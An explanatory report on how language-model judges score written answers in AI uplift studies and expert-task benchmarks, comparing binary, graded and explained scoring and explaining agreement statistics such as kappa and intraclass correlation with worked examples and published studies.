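# Binary, graded and explained scoring by model judges in AI uplift and expert-task evaluations

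## What do these evaluations measure, and what does a model judge do in them?

AI companies, government institutes and university groups test whether AI systems help people do difficult or dangerous work. The tasks range from ordinary expert work, such as planning a laboratory experiment, to hazardous work, such as working out one step toward a biological weapon. The systems tested are mostly large language models (LLMs), the text-producing programs behind chatbots, and the tests often produce a page or more of prose that someone or something must score. Increasingly, another language model does the scoring. Researchers call it an LLM judge, an LLM-as-a-judge or an autograder; this report uses "model judge" for all three.

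A model judge works from a rubric, written instructions that state what an answer must contain to earn each score. A criterion is a requirement in the rubric that a grader can judge separately from the others. The judge can return a yes or no (binary scoring) or a level on an ordered scale of more than two levels (graded scoring), and its instructions may also require written reasons (explained scoring). The form of the score affects how consistent the judge is between runs and from month to month, and how much anyone can conclude from the scores about whether AI assistance makes a difference.

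### From random assignment to a comparison of groups

A human uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that compares people's performance on a task with and without access to an AI system. The design comes from medicine and economics, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with sixteen people who have run such studies. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. The treatment group may use the AI system, typically alongside the internet, while the control group may use only the internet. Both groups do the same tasks under the same time limit. Graders then score the answers, preferably without knowing which group each one came from. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, or their ratio. Because assignment is random, the groups should start out roughly equal in ability, so a gap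 between their results is evidence that the AI caused it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Forty-seven had scientific or technical backgrounds and worked either only with the models or only without them. The other ten switched between the two conditions from task to task, so each served as their own comparison. Control participants had to avoid the AI summaries that search engines show. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours, and every 30 minutes participants submitted their best guess so far and their confidence in it. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without the models and a little over 17% with them.

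The same scores can be expressed in several ways. The assisted group's accuracy is about 12 percentage points higher than the control group's, or a little more than three times as high. The study's headline figure, 4.16, is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), which is larger than the ratio of accuracies.

A cheaper kind of evaluation uses no human participants. A model receives the task and writes instructions for a user, and a grader scores them. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, a methodology from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), call the uplift study the gold standard and offer scored instructions as a substitute that evaluators can automate. The two results are easy to confuse because both are reported as a percentage or a mark out of ten. But a score for instructions is not an uplift, because it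 isn't compared with a control group. It also doesn't account for users who ask the wrong question or disregard the right reply.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models working alone, and their results show the size of that omission. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 0.492, while novices with access to models scored 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. A model's score alone can therefore overstate or understate how well novices do with its help, so a fixed discount can't correct for the difference.

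Some uplift studies have no written answer to score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices with and without LLM help on physical laboratory tasks, and measured whether and how quickly they finished. Other results depend on judging written work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's estimate that non-experts are almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for one hazardous virology procedure with AI than with the internet alone. A person or a model had to judge which of those plans were feasible.

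### Why the answers are prose, and why experts cannot mark them all

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, but a person planning an experiment has no such list, and much of the difficulty is knowing which steps to take and in what order. There is also rarely a single right plan to compare an answer with. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on the analysis of biological data, uses a model judge because two competent analysts may choose different tools, take different numbers of steps and both be right. *FrontierScience* (2026) makes the same distinction among its questions. A program can check the answers in one half by matching a number, an expression or a short phrase. The other half consists of open research problems, which need rubrics to grade.

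Grading with a rubric requires people who understand the subject, and they are scarce and expensive. For hazardous tasks, the evaluator must also trust them with the material. A study in which 100 participants each answer five questions, with three rubric scores per answer, needs 1,500 expert judgements before anyone checks them. Model-only evaluations are larger still. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 149 questions about changes to routine laboratory protocols to nine models, ten times each, for up to 13,410 free-text answers, each with several criteria to check. *Idea2Plan* (2025), which tests how well models write research plans, calls manual grading "prohibitively expensive" and uses a model to answer the yes-or-no questions in its rubric instead.

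Human marking has drawbacks besides cost. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about detective cases, automates marking partly because the answers a person has already marked can influence how they mark the next one. A model judge that starts afresh with each answer avoids this problem, though it may have other faults.

### OpenAI's 2024 study and the arrival of model judges

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) set much of the pattern for these evaluations. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Every participant attempted five written research tasks, one for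 each of five stages in creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the rubrics. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the unwritten know-how those steps require) and innovation. An answer that missed a preliminary step earned no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. The researchers also recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they had found each task. An external specialist with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience assessing biological threats scored the answers. A second external expert confirmed the scores, and a "model autograder" served as a third check. The human graders did not know whether a participant had used GPT-4. OpenAI does not report how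 often the autograder and the experts disagreed, so the study does not show whether the autograder graded well.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, and mean completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only test. OpenAI also turned the graded scores into binary ones by counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it treated as a cause for concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost all the questions, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Scores of 9 and 10 were so rare on four of the five tasks that an analysis at those levels was not useful.

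OpenAI was unsure whether its completeness scores reflected how much participants had found. Answers from participants with GPT-4 tended to be longer. They may have been more complete, or people using a search engine may have found the same details and not bothered to write them down. The rubric could reward only what participants wrote, a limit that applies whether the judge is a human or a model.

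Model judges did more of the grading over the next two years. AISI (2024) reported in May 2024 that it used an LLM to grade some replies in its model evaluations and, where necessary, compared the automated grader with human graders on a subset. In July 2025 AISI published a statistical framework for assessing autograders. In *FrontierScience* and *BenchBench-Protocol*, a model judge does all the routine scoring, and people write the rubrics and do the checking. These are model evaluations, not uplift studies, but LLMs now read participants' work too. Zhang and colleagues had LLM annotators, blind to condition, code the free text for features such as expressed confidence and the correction of major errors.

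### One answer, scored three ways

Suppose the task is to plan how to measure the concentration of blue dye in a sports drink. The usual method compares the drink with solutions of known concentration in a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures how much light a liquid absorbs. A participant writes a sensible plan to make five standard solutions by dilution, zero the instrument on plain water, choose the wavelength that the dye absorbs most strongly, and read the drink's concentration off a line drawn through the standards. However, the plan includes only one reading of each solution. It also includes diluting the drink if it is too strong for the standards, but omits multiplying the result by the dilution factor.

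The judge receives the task, the rubric and the answer. The table below shows scores it might give on five criteria. The graded column uses the scale of Sivakumar and colleagues, where 2 is full credit and 1 is partial credit.

| Criterion | Binary score | Graded score | Written reason, if the judge must give one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards of known strength that span the likely range | Met | 2 | Describes five dilutions of a stock solution |
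| A blank reading to zero the instrument | Met | 2 | Uses plain water |
| A suitable wavelength | Met | 2 | Chooses the dye's absorption peak |
| Repeated readings | Not met | 0 | Takes each reading once |
| Correct treatment of a drink that is too strong | Not met | 1 | Dilutes the drink but never corrects the result for it |
| Total | 3 of 5 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | |

Both columns score the same plan. The difference of ten percentage points comes from the flaw in the last row, which binary scoring treats as a failure and graded scoring as half a success. That difference can decide whether the plan passes. *FrontierScience* builds its ten-point rubrics from pass-or-fail items and counts seven points as a success. If each criterion here carried two points, the plan would fail that threshold with six points under binary scoring and meet it with seven under graded scoring.

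A judge could also give one verdict on the whole answer, but then the rubric has to define what counts as a pass. Someone who followed this plan would get the right concentration for a weak drink but a wrong result for a strong one, with no warning. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this sort of grading, use the established terms "holistic" for a rubric that yields one overall score and "analytic" for one that yields a separate score for each criterion.

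An evaluator chooses a binary or graded scale and decides separately whether the judge must explain its score. The explanations in the last column of the table fit either of the two scores beside them. For example, "Dilutes the drink but never corrects the result for it" is as good a reason for "not met" as it is for a 1. *Autorubric* requires a short explanation with every verdict, whether the criterion is binary, graded or a choice among unordered categories. A study that compares "binary" with "explained" scoring may therefore have changed both the scale and whether the judge gives reasons.

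### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely scores agree when the same judge or another rater scores the same answer again. If a judge scores the dye plan three times and gives it a 7, a 5 and a 7, the judge's reliability is poor, and there is little reason to trust any one of those scores.

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower than others, and leniency is the opposite. A judge that takes one point off every answer still ranks the answers correctly, and it does not change the difference between the groups' scores in an uplift study. But it makes a count of people above a fixed threshold less reliable, because the lost point will move some of them below it. Drift is a change over time in the score that the same answer would receive. It can happen when a provider updates the model behind the judge, and it is hard to notice because evaluators seldom have a reason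 to score old answers again.

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Perfect reliability does not ensure validity. A judge that scored answers by counting their words would give the same answer the same score every time, but the scores would be poor evidence of the answers' quality. Paskov and colleagues group the problems of uplift studies into three established categories.

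*Construct validity* is how well a study's measures and procedures match what it sets out to study. It is weaker when a rubric rewards naming equipment although the question is whether the plan would work, or when the rubric doesn't match the task participants saw. In one long task, Zhang and colleagues accidentally omitted a section of the participants' instructions that three of the ten criteria for the task's last part depended on. They scored participants on the other seven, and warn that a strict comparison with the models, which were scored on all ten, would require grading the models again.

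*Internal validity* is the extent to which a study justifies attributing its result to the AI. Participants in the control group weaken it if they secretly use a chatbot. A judge can also weaken it by scoring polished, machine-written prose higher than plain prose of the same merit, because polished prose will be more common in the treatment group.

*External validity* is the extent to which the effect carries over to other people, settings and outcomes. Better grading cannot provide it. Even if a judge graded paid volunteers' essays perfectly, we still wouldn't know what a determined and well-funded group would achieve.

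### Measuring agreement between a judge and experts

Evaluators usually check a model judge by having experts score a sample of the same answers and comparing the judge's scores with theirs. The expert reference score for an answer is the expert's score, or the average if several experts scored it. Several statistics are commonly used for the comparison, and they measure different things.

For graded scores the simplest is the normalised mean absolute error. Take the distance between the judge's score and the expert reference score on each answer, ignore its sign, average over the answers, and divide by the length of the scale:

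NMAE = (1/n) × Σ |judge's score − expert reference score| ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

An error of zero means the judge's scores match the experts' exactly. If experts give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the judge gives them 1, 3, 5 and 7, the judge is always one point off and the error is 0.10. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) similarly reports that its autograder's overall mark is within 10 per cent of the human one. Such figures are easy to read, but they can make a judge look better than it is. If nearly all the true scores lie between 1 and 3, a judge that gives every answer a 2 will have a small error even though it can't tell good answers from bad.

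The intraclass correlation coefficient deals with that weakness. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = A ÷ (A + R + E)

A is the variance between answers, R is the variance between raters' average levels (their severity), and E is the remaining variance. For the four answers above, the formula gives about 0.93. The "consistency" version ignores severity by leaving R out of the denominator, and it gives 1 for the same scores. If a report gives an intraclass correlation without naming the version, readers can't tell whether the judge was severe. R can be separated from E only if every rater scores the same answers, as in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where twelve graduate students each scored every item on every scale under study.

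The obvious statistic for binary scores is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. If the experts pass 10 of 100 answers and the judge passes 12, with 7 passed by both, then both fail 85 and agreement is 92%.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 85 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

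The judge and the experts agree on 7 passes and 85 failures, so agreement is (7 + 85) ÷ 100, or 92%. A judge that failed every answer without reading it would still reach 90%, because it would agree with the experts on all 90 failures. When success is rare, nearly all the agreement comes from clear failures.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to its own pass rate:

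κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both graders would pass an answer 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of the time and both would fail it 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792 of the time, so pₑ is 0.804. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.59. It would be 1 for perfect agreement, and it is 0 for the judge that fails everybody. Kappa is also lower than raw agreement in tests of real judges. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models score the same research reports against binary criteria, the models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. In another of their tests, a judge matched the reference labels for factual accuracy on 87% of chatbot conversations, with a kappa of 0.642.

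Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake in one number. Sensitivity is the share of truly passing answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly failing answers that it fails. If the experts are right, sensitivity is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, and specificity is 85 ÷ 90, or about 94%. The judge failed three of the ten answers that the experts passed, and five of the twelve that it passed should have failed. In an evaluation of a dangerous capability, the passes matter most, and a judge can reach 92% agreement while getting many of them wrong.

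Sensitivity and specificity also depend less on the mix of answers than agreement and kappa do. If half the answers in a set should pass, agreement for a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity falls to about 82% and kappa rises to about 0.64, even though the judge is no better or worse than before. Comparing the agreement figures of two evaluations with different pass rates is therefore a poor way to compare their judges.

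A practical drawback of sensitivity is that when success is rare, there are few answers to calculate it from. The 94% in this example is calculated from ninety answers, and its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 88% to 98%. The 70% is calculated from only ten, and its interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Even with a hundred expert-marked answers, if only ten pass, the check cannot distinguish a judge that misses one good answer in eight from one that misses more than half.

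## Does yes-or-no scoring make a model judge more reliable?

Binary scoring can mean a single pass-or-fail verdict on a whole answer, or a checklist of yes-or-no marks that a program adds up. A checklist of ten equally weighted criteria allows eleven different totals, so its overall score isn't binary. Nearly all the evidence in favour of yes-or-no scoring concerns checklists, and it gives little support to asking a judge for one verdict on several pages of prose.

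With a checklist, the people who write the rubric decide beforehand how much each flaw counts. If the judge gives only a single verdict, that weighting happens inside the model, where nobody can inspect it.

### How a checklist becomes a score

Rubric authors usually give each criterion a weight, and the score is a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. If all the weights are equal, the score is the share of criteria the answer meets.

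Some rubrics also list errors and give them negative weights. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract these penalties from the points earned but not from the points available, and set negative scores to 0. An answer that earns all six points of a six-point rubric but makes an error worth −1 therefore scores 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. So does an answer that makes no error but misses a one-point requirement. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a system that keeps additions and deductions separate, so that a reader can tell a correct answer with a penalty from a wrong answer with some credit.

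A total score can hide a problem more serious than a small penalty. Suppose the standard solutions in the dye-measuring task count double, because a reading can't be converted into a concentration without them.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards of known strength that span the likely range | 2 | Met | Not met |
| A blank reading to zero the instrument | 1 | Not met | Met |
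| A suitable wavelength | 1 | Met | Met |
| Repeated readings | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Correct treatment of a drink that is too strong | 1 | Met | Met |
| Total | 6 | 4 (67%) | 4 (67%) |

Plan A would produce a rough concentration, while Plan B would produce a careful set of readings but no concentration. With equal weights, Plan B would still score higher, 80% to 60%.

A larger weight helps in a short list. If the standards carried three points, Plan A would score 71% and Plan B 57%, so a pass mark of 70% would separate them. In a long list, the weight soon has to be absurdly large. With twenty other one-point criteria, the indispensable one would need at least nine points for an answer that missed only that step to score below 70%. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use weights from −5 to 5 in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, and call criteria with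 a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, mandatory. But if the positive weights in a rubric add up to 60, an answer that misses one five-point criterion can still score 92%.

The simpler remedy is to pass an answer only if it reaches the pass mark and also meets the indispensable criterion. OpenAI's 2024 rubric treated preliminary steps similarly. Under this rule, the judge's error rate on that criterion matters far more than its average error rate, so evaluators who use the rule should separately check the judge's scores on that criterion against experts' scores.

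### The case for yes-or-no criteria

The main argument for yes-or-no scoring is that it leaves a judge less to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 5, two competent graders can agree on what an answer contains but disagree on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes this problem in rubrics written by the developers of a family of language models. They tried to define five levels for every criterion, but for some criteria the distinctions were too fine even for human experts, so they used yes or no instead. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which had experts rate long answers to clinical questions, similarly merged levels because "partially agree" mostly added variability.

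Errors are also easier to find in a checklist. Anyone can check whether a plan includes a blank reading, but if a judge gives the plan 6 and an expert gives it 8, someone has to work out why the scores differ. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses such disagreements to revise a checklist that reviewers use to appraise published studies. The researchers compared human and model answers to each question, revised the checklist, and compared the answers again in several fields of research. One risk is that a revision could raise agreement by replacing a question with an easier one that matters less.

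Fixing a judge's checklist before grading may improve reliability as much as making its scores yes-or-no. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, model judges first scored answers on a few general qualities, and the correlation between different judges' rankings was 0.35. It rose to 0.82 after the researchers wrote a checklist for each question and froze it before grading. The checklists allow half credit, so the improvement can't come from yes-or-no scoring. The researchers credit the frozen checklists, which made every judge look for the same things. They had not yet tested whether the judges also agreed with human experts.

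On expert-written binary criteria, a good model judge can agree with an expert about as closely as another expert does. For *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, two experts and several model judges marked answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. Cohen's kappa was 0.589 between the two experts, and 0.603 and 0.605 between the experts and the two best judges. A third judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached only 0.535 with the same criteria and format, so the choice of model still made a difference.

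How consistently judges apply a criterion also depends on its subject. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges mark the same research reports, the judges disagreed on 14 to 15% of the criteria about depth or about listing things, and on about 28% of those that called for critical analysis. A question like "Does the report assess the evidence critically?" has only two possible answers, but it leaves almost as much to the reader's judgement as a scale would.

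### What a yes or no can hide

With a binary criterion, a judge has to decide how much is enough instead of how good something is. Unless the rubric sets that threshold, each judge will apply its own. In the dye task, for example, a judge could defensibly mark the uncorrected dilution as "met" or "not met". *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports this kind of pattern in a check of 100 samples, each marked by three experts. When the experts said that an answer failed a rubric item, three model judges agreed 89 to 98% of the time, so their specificity was high. Their sensitivity was lower because they were stricter than the experts about accepting items as met, which the researchers attributed to different readings of partial fulfilment.

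Adding up many criteria should make the total more reliable than any one mark, because random mistakes partly cancel, but this works only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria and the judge wrongly fails one criterion in ten. If the mistakes are independent, the answer loses one point on average, and it loses more than three only about once in eighty times. If the mistakes always occur together, one such answer in ten loses all ten points and the rest lose none. Real criteria are often related, so a judge that misreads one paragraph can wrongly deny an answer the marks for the standards, the range they cover and the line drawn through them. Twenty overlapping criteria therefore provide less information than twenty independent ones.

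A judge can be fairly accurate on each criterion and still get at least one mark wrong on many answers. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on long answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 binary criteria. The judge matched the human mark in 78.0% of 819 decisions, and in 80.7% when the prompt included five marked examples. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with about 80% accuracy would get every mark right on only one in five answers with seven criteria each. A smaller model that other researchers trained specifically on this task reached 86.8%.

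The list can also leave out a valid answer. A chemist could measure the dye without separate standard solutions by adding known amounts of dye to samples of the drink and calculating the original amount from the readings. An expert would accept this established method, but a judge that applies the criterion literally would fail it every time. Repeated scoring would show perfect reliability, and only someone who understood the chemistry would notice the problem.

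### A small test of different kinds of rubric

Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, compared several kinds of rubric in a setting where experts disagree over details that matter. They used 557 short answers by 215 postgraduate students on a course about ventilators for critically ill patients. ChatGPT graded the answers in five separate sessions using the human grader's rubric, and the researchers compared its average mark with the human's.

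Some rubric items were checklists, with one mark for each treatment option the student named. Others described levels of quality, from "excellent" to "not evident". The table shows the average intraclass correlation between ChatGPT and the human grader for each type of item, using a version that counts it as disagreement when one grader is harsher than the other.

| Type of rubric item | What earns the marks | Intraclass correlation |
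|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Naming each listed option | 0.198 |
| Prescriptive | An answer that fits a described level of quality | 0.083 |
| Evaluative | Explaining how the evidence supports a choice | 0.047 |
| Analytic | The number, accuracy and quality of the options given | 0.038 |

The checklist items had the highest agreement, but 0.198 is still poor. The study can't show that the checklist format caused the advantage, because each type of rubric was used for different questions. Recognising the name of a treatment is easier than judging an explanation of the evidence for it, whatever form the score takes. There was also only one human grader, so some of the disagreement may come from that person's own inconsistency.

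ChatGPT's marks were much more consistent with each other than with the human grader's. The average of its five sessions had a reliability of 0.93 as calculated in the body of the paper (the abstract gives 0.87). But it marked 1.34 points lower than the human grader on a ten-point scale, and for 63% of answers Jade and Yartsev judged the gap too large for a high-stakes examination.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

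The most relevant experiment for uplift research comes from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (April 2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues tested whether elaborate grading procedures bring a model judge's scores closer to experts' scores than a plain prompt does. They used four sets of texts that people had already graded.

| Data set | Texts | Expert score |
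|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 school essays | 1 to 6 |
| HarmBench | 596 model replies to harmful requests | 0 to 3, the sum of three graders' yes-or-no marks |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers to questions about laboratory biology | One point per criterion, with 1 to 22 criteria per question |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts by AI agents at a computer-based biology task | 0 to 6 |

The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers tried five methods.

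In the *single-rubric* method, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one score in one call. In the *list-of-items* method, the judge considers one criterion per call and returns 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results. *Metaprompting* has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail before grading. *Criteria decomposition* has a model break a general rubric into smaller criteria, whose weights a program then adjusts. The fifth method uses DSPy, a software tool that automatically searches for better prompt wording. The researchers used list-of-items only on the two biology sets and decomposition only on the other two, so they tested four of the five methods on each set.

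The measure was the normalised mean absolute error against the expert score. On the 48 biology answers, the two methods that bear most directly on checklists gave these errors and 95% confidence intervals:

| Judge | Error, single rubric | Error, item by item | Interval, single rubric | Interval, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.086 to 0.163 | 0.096 to 0.201 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.086 to 0.191 | 0.099 to 0.199 |
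| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.102 to 0.205 | 0.096 to 0.175 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.125 to 0.238 | 0.100 to 0.209 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.207 to 0.323 | 0.109 to 0.208 |

On a question with ten criteria, GPT-4.1's error of 0.120 means that its score was 1.2 points away from the experts' on average. Grading item by item increased its error by about a quarter of a point, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same change cut the error from about 2.6 points to 1.6, and the intervals barely touch. The choice of model mattered much less with item-by-item grading, where the five judges' errors ranged from 0.136 to 0.155, than with a single rubric, where they ranged from 0.120 to 0.263. The researchers suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

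The biology rubric gave one point for each criterion and no partial points, so the underlying marks were binary under both methods. The table therefore does not compare binary with graded scoring. The output changed from one total to a series of yes-or-no marks, and the number of calls rose from one to as many as 22. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done better because it faced a simpler question each time, or only because it no longer had to add up the marks. An experiment that asked for all the separate marks in one call could distinguish these explanations.

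The benefit also did not carry over to the other biology set, TwistDNA, where the item-by-item error was higher for all five judges. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.038 to 0.086, though the intervals overlap here too.

RAND's headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure comes from comparisons with deliberately modest baselines on two of the four data sets. On HarmBench the baseline was Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading, with an error of 0.346. On TwistDNA it was GPT-4.1 nano, a cheaper relative of the judges under test, with an error of 0.129. Both baselines also used a single-rubric prompt, so the figure measures the gain from replacing a weak judge with a stronger one. Comparisons with alternative methods using the same judge are better evidence for the plain single-rubric method.

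With GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, a single rubric had the lowest error, at 0.098, compared with 0.235 after decomposition, 0.436 after metaprompting and 0.469 after DSPy. The differences were smaller on the essays, where metaprompting did about as well as the original rubric. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted its prompt too closely to the machine-written practice answers they used to tune it. The decomposition result is a reason for caution about checklists. Judges could apply the expert-written biology criteria one by one without much loss, but the HarmBench criteria, which a model produced by breaking up a general rubric, more than doubled GPT-4.1's error.

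The researchers also ran a pilot with three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory biology. Their error on the 48 answers was 0.187. GPT-4.1's error was lower, but adjusting for differences between individual graders shrank the gap to 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The judge cost about 16 cents and took 16 seconds, while each assistant cost $240 and took four hours.

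The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The researchers cite cost, delay and the difficulty of reproducing results, since many of these models don't let users set the randomness of their output to zero. A model that reasons before it scores may handle 22 criteria in one call without trouble, which would make item-by-item grading less useful. Dev and colleagues also ran each method only once per judge, so their intervals reflect the choice of answers but not how much a score would change on a second run.

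Dev and colleagues credit the 48 biology items to earlier RAND work by Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. Persaud, Lee and colleagues built an autograder to score instructions for common laboratory techniques and used it to compare 11 language models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest. Preliminary checks suggested that the autograder was on a par with human experts, but the researchers called for a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also listed rubric clarity and the order of steps as unsolved problems. A checklist is poorly suited to checking order because a protocol can contain every required step in a sequence that would ruin the experiment.

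The two RAND studies share their material, so neither independently confirms the other. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of a leading system or of a participant working with one.

### HealthBench and the limits of expert agreement

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle conversations about health, is much larger. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. A model judge decides whether each reply meets each criterion.

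OpenAI also checked the judge against physicians, on a much narrower set of criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 34 criteria for that check. The judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds, using the harmonic mean, an average that is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. Physicians gave a "met" verdict 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

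Agreement between the judge and the physicians ranged from 55 to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. In 22.5% of cases, physicians who marked the same reply on the same criterion disagreed on the verdict. Yes-or-no scoring left this room for interpretation even though trained people were applying criteria that physicians had written.

Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the particular case. Physicians agreed on replies that were clearly good or clearly bad and split over borderline ones, which is what a hidden threshold would produce. Part of that pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same verdicts to measure both quality and disagreement, but a weaker version remained when they left the case in question out of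 the quality measure. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

A model judge that agrees with a physician as well as another physician does may not be an adequate substitute, because its disagreements can have different consequences. If doctors differ mostly from case to case, averaging more doctors' scores will remove much of the difference. But a model judge with a fixed misreading of a criterion will repeat it on every answer, and in an uplift study that error can favour one group.

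### Binary against three levels on the same answers

The fairest test has judges score the same answers on the same criteria and changes only the number of levels. Without that control, the comparison is easy to misread. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the judge matched the reference label exactly on 87% of conversations for the one binary criterion, but on only 38 to 58% for the four graded ones. However, it was within one level on 85 to 93% of the graded labels. One graded criterion, naturalness, scored higher than the binary one on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the formats on these figures because each criterion measures something different.

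Sharma and colleagues compared binary and three-level scoring on the same research reports. Macro-F1 against human labels was about 0.72 to 0.76 with binary verdicts and about 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. Part of that gap arises because random guessing would score 0.50 with two equally common labels but 0.33 with three. As a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, the binary results are roughly 0.44 to 0.52 and the three-level results 0.30 to 0.36. Binary scoring still does better after this rough adjustment, but by a smaller margin.

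*DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, reached the same conclusion with three judges and 3,695 human-reviewed labels from 12 reports. Binary scoring had the higher macro-F1 for every judge. However, the judges chose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", and never answered a yes-or-no question. The researchers made the scores binary afterwards by counting the last two options as failures in both the judges' and the humans' labels.

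Merging levels in this way can raise the percentage of agreement but never lower it. Suppose a judge and an expert give the same three-level verdict on 70 criteria out of 100, and 20 of their 30 disagreements are between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". If those two levels are merged, they agree on 90, although neither has changed any judgement. The higher figure is useful if the evaluation is only meant to measure whether an answer fully meets each criterion. It isn't evidence that the judge reads answers more accurately, and it may not apply to a judge that must choose between yes and no from the start.

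The rule for merging score levels can also distort the comparison. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on records of AI agents using software tools, where a program supplies the correct verdict. Judges could answer 0, 0.5 or 1. To make a binary version, the researchers converted every 0.5 to whichever verdict the program had given, so a judge that always answered 0.5 would have earned a perfect score. The correlation between the binary and three-level rankings of judges was only 0.03. The researchers recommend keeping three levels because the middle verdict carries information about the judge's uncertainty. Their result is a good reason not to merge levels by that rule, but it provides little evidence about *DRBench Pro*'s rule, which treats a partial verdict as a failure whoever gives it.

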